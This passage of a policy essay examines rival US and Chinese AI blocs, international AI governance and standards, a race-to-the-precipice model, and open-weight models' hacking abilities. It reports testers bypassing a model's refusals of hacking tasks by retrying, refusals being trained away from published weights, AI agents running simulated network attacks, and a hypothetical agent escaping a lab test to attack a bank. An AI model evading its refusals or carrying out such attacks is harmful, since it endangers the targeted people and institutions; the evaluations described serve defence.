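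Cheap electricity works in a similar way. Paraguay joined Pax Silica on 23 October, offering hydropower and minerals, according to The Rio Times' *Paraguay Joins US AI Pact as Member No. 26* (2026). A week later, La Nación's *Paraguay atraerá histórico proyecto de IA por USD 12.000 millones* (2026) reported plans for a $12 billion AI project, equal to about a quarter of Paraguay's economic output. A government eager for a project that large may sell its electricity too cheaply. It would be in a stronger position if it sold the power in stages and made later contracts depend on what the first data centre delivered.

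Votes matter more to Beijing than to Washington. Brazil and Indonesia make WAICO look like more than a group of China's close partners, so they can probably ask for more than their single votes would suggest. Pax Silica has no formal voting, and a small member there has little to bargain with except its willingness to sign.

### Togo as a check

Togo, a low-income country in West Africa, has about 9 million people and an annual output of roughly $10 billion, less than the announced cost of the project in Paraguay. It has phosphate and a busy port, but it imports some of its electricity and is not a major source of the minerals the two powers are competing for. Pax Silica has no African members.

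Togo has signed the WAICO agreement, so it could get a vote there. China's training pledge might also give it a few training places a year. Neither would bring it any AI chips. Togo can download open-weight models on the same terms as a rich country, but it would have to pay someone to run them.

Togo can still use AI well. During the Covid-19 pandemic, its government worked with American researchers who used machine learning and mobile-phone records to identify poor people for cash payments. This required skilled partners and Togo's own data, not a place in a bloc. But Togo could not make a foreign company build a data centre, lower its prices or support a local language.

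Countries like Togo would do better to negotiate as a group. If the African Union bought computing time for many governments, suppliers would have a reason to compete for the contract. China has promised the African Union a centre for applying AI, so the union's members could start by asking for computing time there and a say in what the centre works on.

### Can Southeast Asia still hedge?

Wong and colleagues think members of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) can use both American and Chinese technology if they strengthen their own industries. Of the eleven members, only Thailand and Timor-Leste have joined neither Pax Silica nor WAICO. Malaysia says its neutrality includes buying chips from both Nvidia and Huawei. It handles 13% of the world's outsourced chip assembly, testing and packaging, so companies on both sides have reason to stay on good terms with it.

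The same article describes the region's weaknesses. Malaysia needs 50,000 engineers but produces only 5,000 engineering graduates a year. Coal and gas generate about 70% of the electricity in the six largest data-centre markets, and Indonesia had blackouts in mid-2026. For Cambodia and Laos, developing skills matters far more than hedging, because they have little to offer either side.

The argument is right about products, since a bank in Jakarta can run a Chinese model on American chips. It is less convincing about chips, because Malaysia quickly complied with the November rule.

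That rule was also a test of whether ASEAN would act together. Washington announced it on 15 November, a day before leaders were due to begin their summit in Manila, but Malaysia and Singapore still responded separately. A joint refusal would be hard to sustain because members' interests differ. The licence requirement covers Malaysia and Singapore but not the Philippines, which could attract data centres that would otherwise have gone to Malaysia.

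A shared system for checking customers, similar to the one the UAE has proposed, would be more realistic. If Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand kept one register of data-centre clients, they could offer Washington better information in return for quicker licences, and a dishonest company could not evade checks by moving across the border. The Philippines could join to reassure suppliers before it had a problem. The countries would still be hedging, because they could buy Chinese software and equipment while accepting limits on how they used American chips.

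### Ore, data and customers

CEC Philippines argues that Pax Silica would keep the Philippines subordinate, supplying resources and industrial sites while foreign companies and well-connected local ones took most of the value. Critics in Beltran's *Philippines' Pax Silica AI hub plan slammed for mineral 'plunder'* (2026) made a similar complaint. China's partners have reason to share this worry, since Chinese companies sell cloud services alongside their free models and own most of Indonesia's nickel refineries.

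The charge is partly out of date on raw materials. Indonesia now exports refined nickel instead of ore, and Chinese investment contributed more to that change than Pax Silica has yet contributed in any mining country. But hosting a refinery doesn't necessarily mean local companies learn to build the next one. If foreigners own the plant, import the machinery and take most of the profits tax-free, the host country has moved up one stage in the supply chain without gaining much control over it.

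The charge about data is weaker for countries that run open-weight models on their own servers. But governments can also give up some control over data in trade negotiations before they choose a model, as Indonesia's trade terms with Washington show.

The claim that both powers want customers is the hardest to dispute. Marcos, who supports Pax Silica, said after the Manila summit that "Members of ASEAN should not be only customers of AI." India has gone furthest towards becoming more than a customer, by paying for shared computing and requiring very little from either bloc. Few countries have India's budget or engineers, but most could ask for more in a contract.

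New Clark City is a good place for Manila to start because the terms are still open. Manila could require investors to train Filipino engineers for senior jobs, buy a growing share of parts locally and publish how many people they employ. BCDA has not yet set the rent from the third year onwards, so it could charge less to companies that meet those conditions and more to those that only want cheap land.

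## What the blocs do to common standards and safety rules

The United States and China still discuss AI rules with each other in a few places. Both endorsed the New Delhi Declaration in February 2026 and took part in the United Nations' talks in July. In September they agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. None of these arrangements can stop a developer from releasing a dangerous model, and neither Pax Silica nor WAICO has yet written a technical standard.

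### New Delhi and the United Nations

The New Delhi Declaration came from the AI Impact Summit of 18–19 February, part of a series that Britain started at Bletchley Park in 2023. CADE's *AI Impact Summit in New Delhi adopts declaration* reports that 91 countries and international organisations endorsed it. They included the United States, China, Russia, Iran and the EU, according to MeriTalk. The United States had refused to sign the declaration at the previous summit, in Paris in 2025.

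The New Delhi declaration was easier to sign because it is voluntary and commits signatories to very little. The 28 signatories at Bletchley focused on safety, while those in New Delhi stressed security and "industry-led voluntary measures", which MeriTalk considers close to the Trump administration's position. The word "safety" does not appear in the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft from eight days before the summit. The text could also appeal to China because it respects national sovereignty and supports wider access to AI. In the draft, governments only "take note of" most of the summit's initiatives, a diplomatic way to acknowledge something without supporting it.

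The UN has two newer bodies for AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel has 40 experts who review the evidence each year. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings together all 193 member states and first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July.

The United States opposed the panel. When the General Assembly appointed its members in February, 117 countries voted in favour and only the United States and Paraguay voted against. American allies in Europe and Asia voted the same way as China, so the members of Pax Silica did not vote as a bloc.

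The United States still went to Geneva, but only at working level. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that Katie Strickland, an adviser in the White House science office, spoke there about AI adoption and economic growth. According to a Chinese research institute, in *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai*, China has told the UN that development is a fundamental human right in the digital era and that a few developed countries must not dictate the rules.

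Most governments have priorities closer to China's. In more than 1,500 written submissions before the meeting, governments were the only group to rank capacity building first, while most other groups put safety first.

The panel's first report gives both powers reason to worry, because it found that AI agents' ability to complete software tasks doubles roughly every four to seven months while reliable ways to control them lag behind. But the co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, made no policy recommendations because they thought these would politicise the evidence. The panel has a three-year mandate, but the dialogue is mandated for only one more session, in New York in May 2027.

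### The US-China dialogue and its incident channel

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI. The United States sent technical experts, while China sent political and foreign-policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Trump and Xi discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing, according to Stan's *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (2026).

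The first official US-China AI talks of Trump's second term came in September, with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent due to lead the American side (Chen, 2026, *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*). At the time, Trump was publicly rejecting AI guardrails, according to Roytburg (2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*).

On 25 September, during Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue on AI to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. Beijing confirmed both the next day in almost the same words, as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The White House used Trump's preferred term for the technology, "super intelligence".

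Bessent wanted each government to alert the other quickly if a model from its own country caused a serious incident. By mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after one was sent, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

If an AI agent escaped from a test at a Chinese laboratory and began attacking a bank in Ohio, the laboratory would have to know to tell Beijing, and Beijing would have to decide whether the incident was serious enough to report. Someone in Washington would then have to pass the warning to the bank in time. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that leaders will have created "a channel rather than a process" unless there are agencies able to test models, set thresholds and authorise a response.

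US and Chinese trade negotiators now do most of the two countries' coordination on AI, according to Reuters reporting cited by Fudan University. Their frequent meetings help, but they also negotiate over chips and tariffs, so either side could be tempted to withhold cooperation on safety until it got something in return.

Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, and China said in its account that AI should stay "always under human control" (Thorbecke, 2026, *The AI arms race has a new front*). Bessent went further and said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. No written statement after the talks included that promise (Voice of America, 2026, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). The talks may therefore have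 produced a shared principle, but they produced no text that either side could hold the other to.

| Arrangement | What it can do | What it cannot do |
|---|---|---|
| New Delhi Declaration | Record shared aims and point to voluntary tools | Oblige anyone to test or restrict a model |
| UN scientific panel | Give all governments the same evidence | Set rules |
| UN Global Dialogue | Let every state discuss AI, including those in neither bloc | Bind states, or continue after May 2027 without a new mandate |
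| US-China dialogue and channel | Carry warnings and let officials compare risks | Commit other countries, or require a developer to act |

### How a technical standard is made

A technical standard is a published specification, such as a data format or a test method, that lets different companies' products work together or lets buyers compare them. Two international systems matter most for AI.

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) write AI standards in a joint committee called SC 42. Each participating country has one vote, which its national standards body casts. A standard usually takes about three years:

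1. A national body proposes a project. Enough members have to approve it, and several have to promise experts.
2. A working group writes the drafts. Many of its experts work for companies that would use the standard.
3. The national bodies vote. A draft passes if at least two thirds of the participating members that vote support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.
4. The experts deal with the remaining comments, and ISO and IEC publish the standard.

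If 40 participating countries vote, a draft needs 27 votes in favour, and 11 votes against are enough to block it.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU) is a UN agency whose members are governments, though companies can also join and propose text. Study groups prepare its standards, which the ITU calls recommendations. A routine technical text can pass after a four-week comment period if nobody raises a substantial objection. A text with consequences for policy or regulation goes through a slower process, and a single government can block its approval at the final meeting. A study group's decision to treat a text as routine engineering can therefore affect whether it is approved.

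Standards from both systems are voluntary until a government or a buyer requires them.

### Votes, tenders and installed equipment

Either Pax Silica, with 26 member countries, or WAICO, with 38 founders, could block a draft in the ISO example if enough of its members joined the committee and voted together, but neither could easily pass one alone. If both blocs always voted as a unit, the likely result would be deadlock, and companies would take their specifications elsewhere.

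Procurement can influence which standards companies follow more than votes in standards bodies do. When a city writes a standard into a tender, every bidder must meet it. World Trade Organization rules also require governments to base technical regulations on relevant international standards, so a company whose design becomes an ISO or ITU standard has a better chance of meeting the rules in many countries.

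Equipment already in use can set a standard before a committee meets. If a city has 10,000 cameras that send video in one format, the next supplier has to support that format. Software standards can spread the same way. In 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect AI models to tools and data. Chinese companies such as Alibaba and Baidu soon supported it because developers were using it, without any agreement between Washington and Beijing.

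### The dispute over facial recognition

Facial recognition shows how these kinds of influence work together. In December 2019 the Financial Times, citing leaked documents, reported that Chinese companies including ZTE, Dahua and China Telecom were proposing ITU standards for facial recognition and video surveillance. One draft listed race and skin colour among the features a system should store.

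Critics objected that the drafts went beyond engineering and described how to watch people. Human-rights groups and data-protection specialists are much less represented in ITU study groups than telecoms companies are, so they had little chance to object during drafting. African, Middle Eastern and Asian governments often adopt ITU standards as policy, and many were already buying surveillance equipment from China. A supplier that had helped write a standard could immediately meet a tender based on it.

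The companies also have a fair case, because they made much of the equipment and a common format helps a city replace one supplier with another. China did not control the whole field either. The most influential accuracy tests came from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and Chinese companies submitted their algorithms to them because buyers everywhere looked at the results. A respected test can therefore work as a standard even if no international body has voted on it.

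The blocs now compete over how to test general-purpose AI. Tanner and colleagues report that in July 2026 the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government research institute, used an ITU summit to invite organizations worldwide to pool their methods for evaluating models. An ITU study group is also doing its own work on benchmarking. China is therefore pursuing common tests through an established UN agency before WAICO is ready to write any.

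Neither bloc had produced a technical standard by early December 2026, as both are far too new to have taken one through the ISO process. WAICO is supposed to coordinate standards for classifying the risks of large models, according to *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai*, but it was still organising itself in the autumn. Pax Silica has no standards committee, but its cargo-checking system for Panama might become a standard in practice. The State Department plans to extend the system to other member economies if the pilot works, according to Tanner and colleagues. A shipper in Chile might then have to supply its data in the American format to get through customs quickly.

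The next dispute will probably be about AI agents, and some experts whom Tanner and colleagues consulted expect the United States and China to split over standards for them. If American and Chinese agents prove their identity in different ways, a bank in Jakarta will have to support both methods or refuse one country's agents. Shared rules for identifying agents would also help investigators trace an attack.

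### Could rival blocs make a race more dangerous?

A developer that fears losing to a rival may spend less time on safety tests. *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, models this worry formally. Several teams try to build a powerful AI first. Each chooses a safety level between 0 and 1, which is the probability that its AI will be safe if it wins. Safety work slows a team down, so a team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins.

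A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

Take two teams that know each other's capability, with the leader ahead by *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the other team can overtake it only by cutting its own safety to just below *s* − *d*. Winning that way is worth about *s* − *d* to the second team, and letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The second team stays behind as long as *s*(1 − *e*) is at least *s* − *d*, which means that the leader can safely go up to:

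*s* = *d* ÷ *e*, to a maximum of 1

| Leader's advantage (*d*) | Enmity (*e*) | Chance that the winning AI is safe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 25% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 12.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 25% |

In this model, halving the leader's advantage does as much harm as doubling the enmity. Blocs could affect both. Public appeals to choose a side probably increase enmity. Export controls are meant to preserve the American lead, and if they work, the leader has more time for safety. But they can make the race more dangerous if they mostly make China more determined to catch up. Chinese commentators quoted by Asia Times (2026) expect further American curbs to push Chinese companies towards self-sufficiency.

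Some evidence from 2025 and 2026 fits the argument that racing weakens safety rules. In 2025 the United States declined to sign the Paris declaration and made winning the race the theme of its AI Action Plan. Its June 2026 executive order asks developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to a frontier model before release, but this is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out mandatory licensing. The EU postponed its AI Act's duties for high-risk systems by 16 months. These decisions also had domestic causes, such as companies' complaints about cost, so they are weak evidence that the blocs themselves lowered safety.

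However, other evidence suggests that the two governments share some safety concerns. Both moved to restrict models that can find or exploit software flaws, despite the commercial cost. Participants in the discussion that Tanner and colleagues summarise also noted that Chinese AI law uses the same broad risk categories as the international safety reports, namely misuse, malfunction and systemic risk.

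The model has one race with one winner, whereas real developers release new AI systems every few months and learn from one another. It also leaves out that safety work can make a product more useful, so it doesn't always slow a company down. The teams in 2026 are companies, and Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would still compete with one another if the US and China were on good terms. In the full version of the model, extra teams can increase the danger, so grouping countries into two blocs helps little if each bloc still contains several competing developers.

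### Would two parties find it easier to agree?

Two parties have one relationship to negotiate, compared with 45 among ten. With only two, each can more easily see whether the other is keeping its promises, and neither can hope to leave the burden to someone else. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their missile defences in a two-party treaty in 1972, when each led a much tighter bloc than Pax Silica or WAICO.

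For an agreement to last, both sides must also expect to gain more from keeping it for years than from breaking it once. This is the usual result in models where the same two players meet repeatedly. Secret violations make an agreement less stable, because neither side can respond to cheating it can't see. A limit on training runs would be easier to check than a promise to test carefully, since large runs need data centres full of chips.

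The September channel fits the two-party argument, because Washington and Beijing created it without waiting for any other government. But they did not need blocs to do so. The UN panel found that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15%, so an agreement between them would cover most frontier development, whichever group countries such as Kazakhstan or Chile had joined.

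Recruiting partners could help enforce a limit, because the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea make equipment or memory that any large training run needs. But neither the United States nor China can negotiate for its partners. Pax Silica's members did not follow the United States in the UN vote, and WAICO's agreement does not give China authority over Brazil or Indonesia.

The blocs could also draw attention away from shared talks. Several participants in the discussion told Tanner and colleagues that Pax Silica and WAICO together might make AI governance look like a contest between two sides. A proposal for common incident reports could then fail because of who suggested it. On the evidence so far, direct talks have made agreement somewhat easier, and the blocs have done little to help.

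### Why published weights cannot be recalled

Downloadable models are the hardest case for any agreement. Once a company publishes a model's weights, it permanently loses the power to monitor, block or withdraw any copy, and users can often train away the model's refusals, as the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally refused hacking tasks, but AISI's testers got past those refusals by trying again a few times, without retraining the model.

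One bloc's safeguards don't stop attackers from using the other bloc's models. If Anthropic refuses to help someone attack a hospital in London, the attacker can download a Chinese model and run it in a third country. China has the same problem, because its proposed ban on exporting malware-generating AI wouldn't stop attackers from using an American open-weight model or stolen access to a closed one.

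The delay between closed and open models gives defenders some time to prepare. AISI found that the best open-weight models it tested, GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro, matched the hacking ability of closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the delay had been six to ten months. AISI also estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Anthropic's closed Opus 4.6, but $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro.

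In July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested Moonshot's model before its weights were released. The main exercise was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts. In a separate test on 41 flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, it never gained full control of the target, while the best models did so in about half the cases.

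The comparison probably understates how useful Kimi K3 is to a real attacker. The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability, whereas Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. However, the simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm.

### What Moonshot took out of Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot tried to deal with this problem before publishing its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. It removed cyber-related material from the model's training data and from the exercises used for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success, but kept the general programming material. The company wanted to avoid releasing weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (Baptista, 2026).

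Moonshot says it cut the hacking skills of Kimi K3.1 Pro. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the released version solved 81% of the tasks, compared with 90.5% for a version without the cuts. The older Kimi K3 scored 33.3% on the same test, and DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 85.7% (Constantin, 2026, *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*).

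The filtering doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But it removed only 9.5 of the 57.2 points that the new model would otherwise have gained over Kimi K3, or about a sixth. Much of the remaining ability probably comes from programming skill, because a model that is good at finding bugs to fix can also find bugs to exploit.

Removing dangerous material from training data has a clear advantage over teaching a model to refuse, because users can't unlock knowledge that the model never learned. *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by O'Brien and colleagues, found that models trained without certain biological-weapons material resisted extensive attempts to teach it to them afterwards. But the models could still use dangerous information supplied in a request, and hacking knowledge may be harder to filter out because much of it overlaps with ordinary programming.

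Moonshot's decision also shows why restraint by one company achieves little. An attacker who wants a stronger open model for hacking can use the one from DeepSeek, a Chinese rival. Moonshot gave up some of its model's ability without any promise that rivals would do the same. A common limit for open releases would remove that disadvantage. Since the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, Beijing could introduce one without waiting for a treaty. American developers would need a similar limit as their own open models improved.

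### What British officials found about attackers

Attackers already use open models. On 24 November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that use AI (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers use software that security teams originally wrote to test their own defences. It lets AI agents search for weaknesses and exploit them, and the attackers combine it with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

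Keeping weights private makes misuse easier to detect but doesn't prevent all of it, because resellers can provide access to closed models. Martin's report does not specify which countries' models the attackers preferred, so it does not support blaming the rise on Chinese open weights alone.

One of the tools, Artex, was reportedly used in an October breach at the European Commission. The FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it. The NCSC found that such tools work quickly, search exhaustively and cost little to run on many targets at once. But they exploited no new kinds of weakness, and their activity was usually easy to detect. Ordinary security practices, such as removing forgotten passwords and protecting exposed systems, would have prevented nearly everything the agency had seen.

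That makes defence a realistic subject for cooperation between the blocs, even if they can't agree on which models to publish. A warning through the US-China channel could give hospitals and banks in both countries time to repair the flaws that a dangerous model was good at finding, though it could not recall the model itself. Poorer countries would need the same warning, but the channel currently doesn't include them. WAICO could pass the warning to its members if China shared it, and Washington could pass it to the members of Pax Silica.
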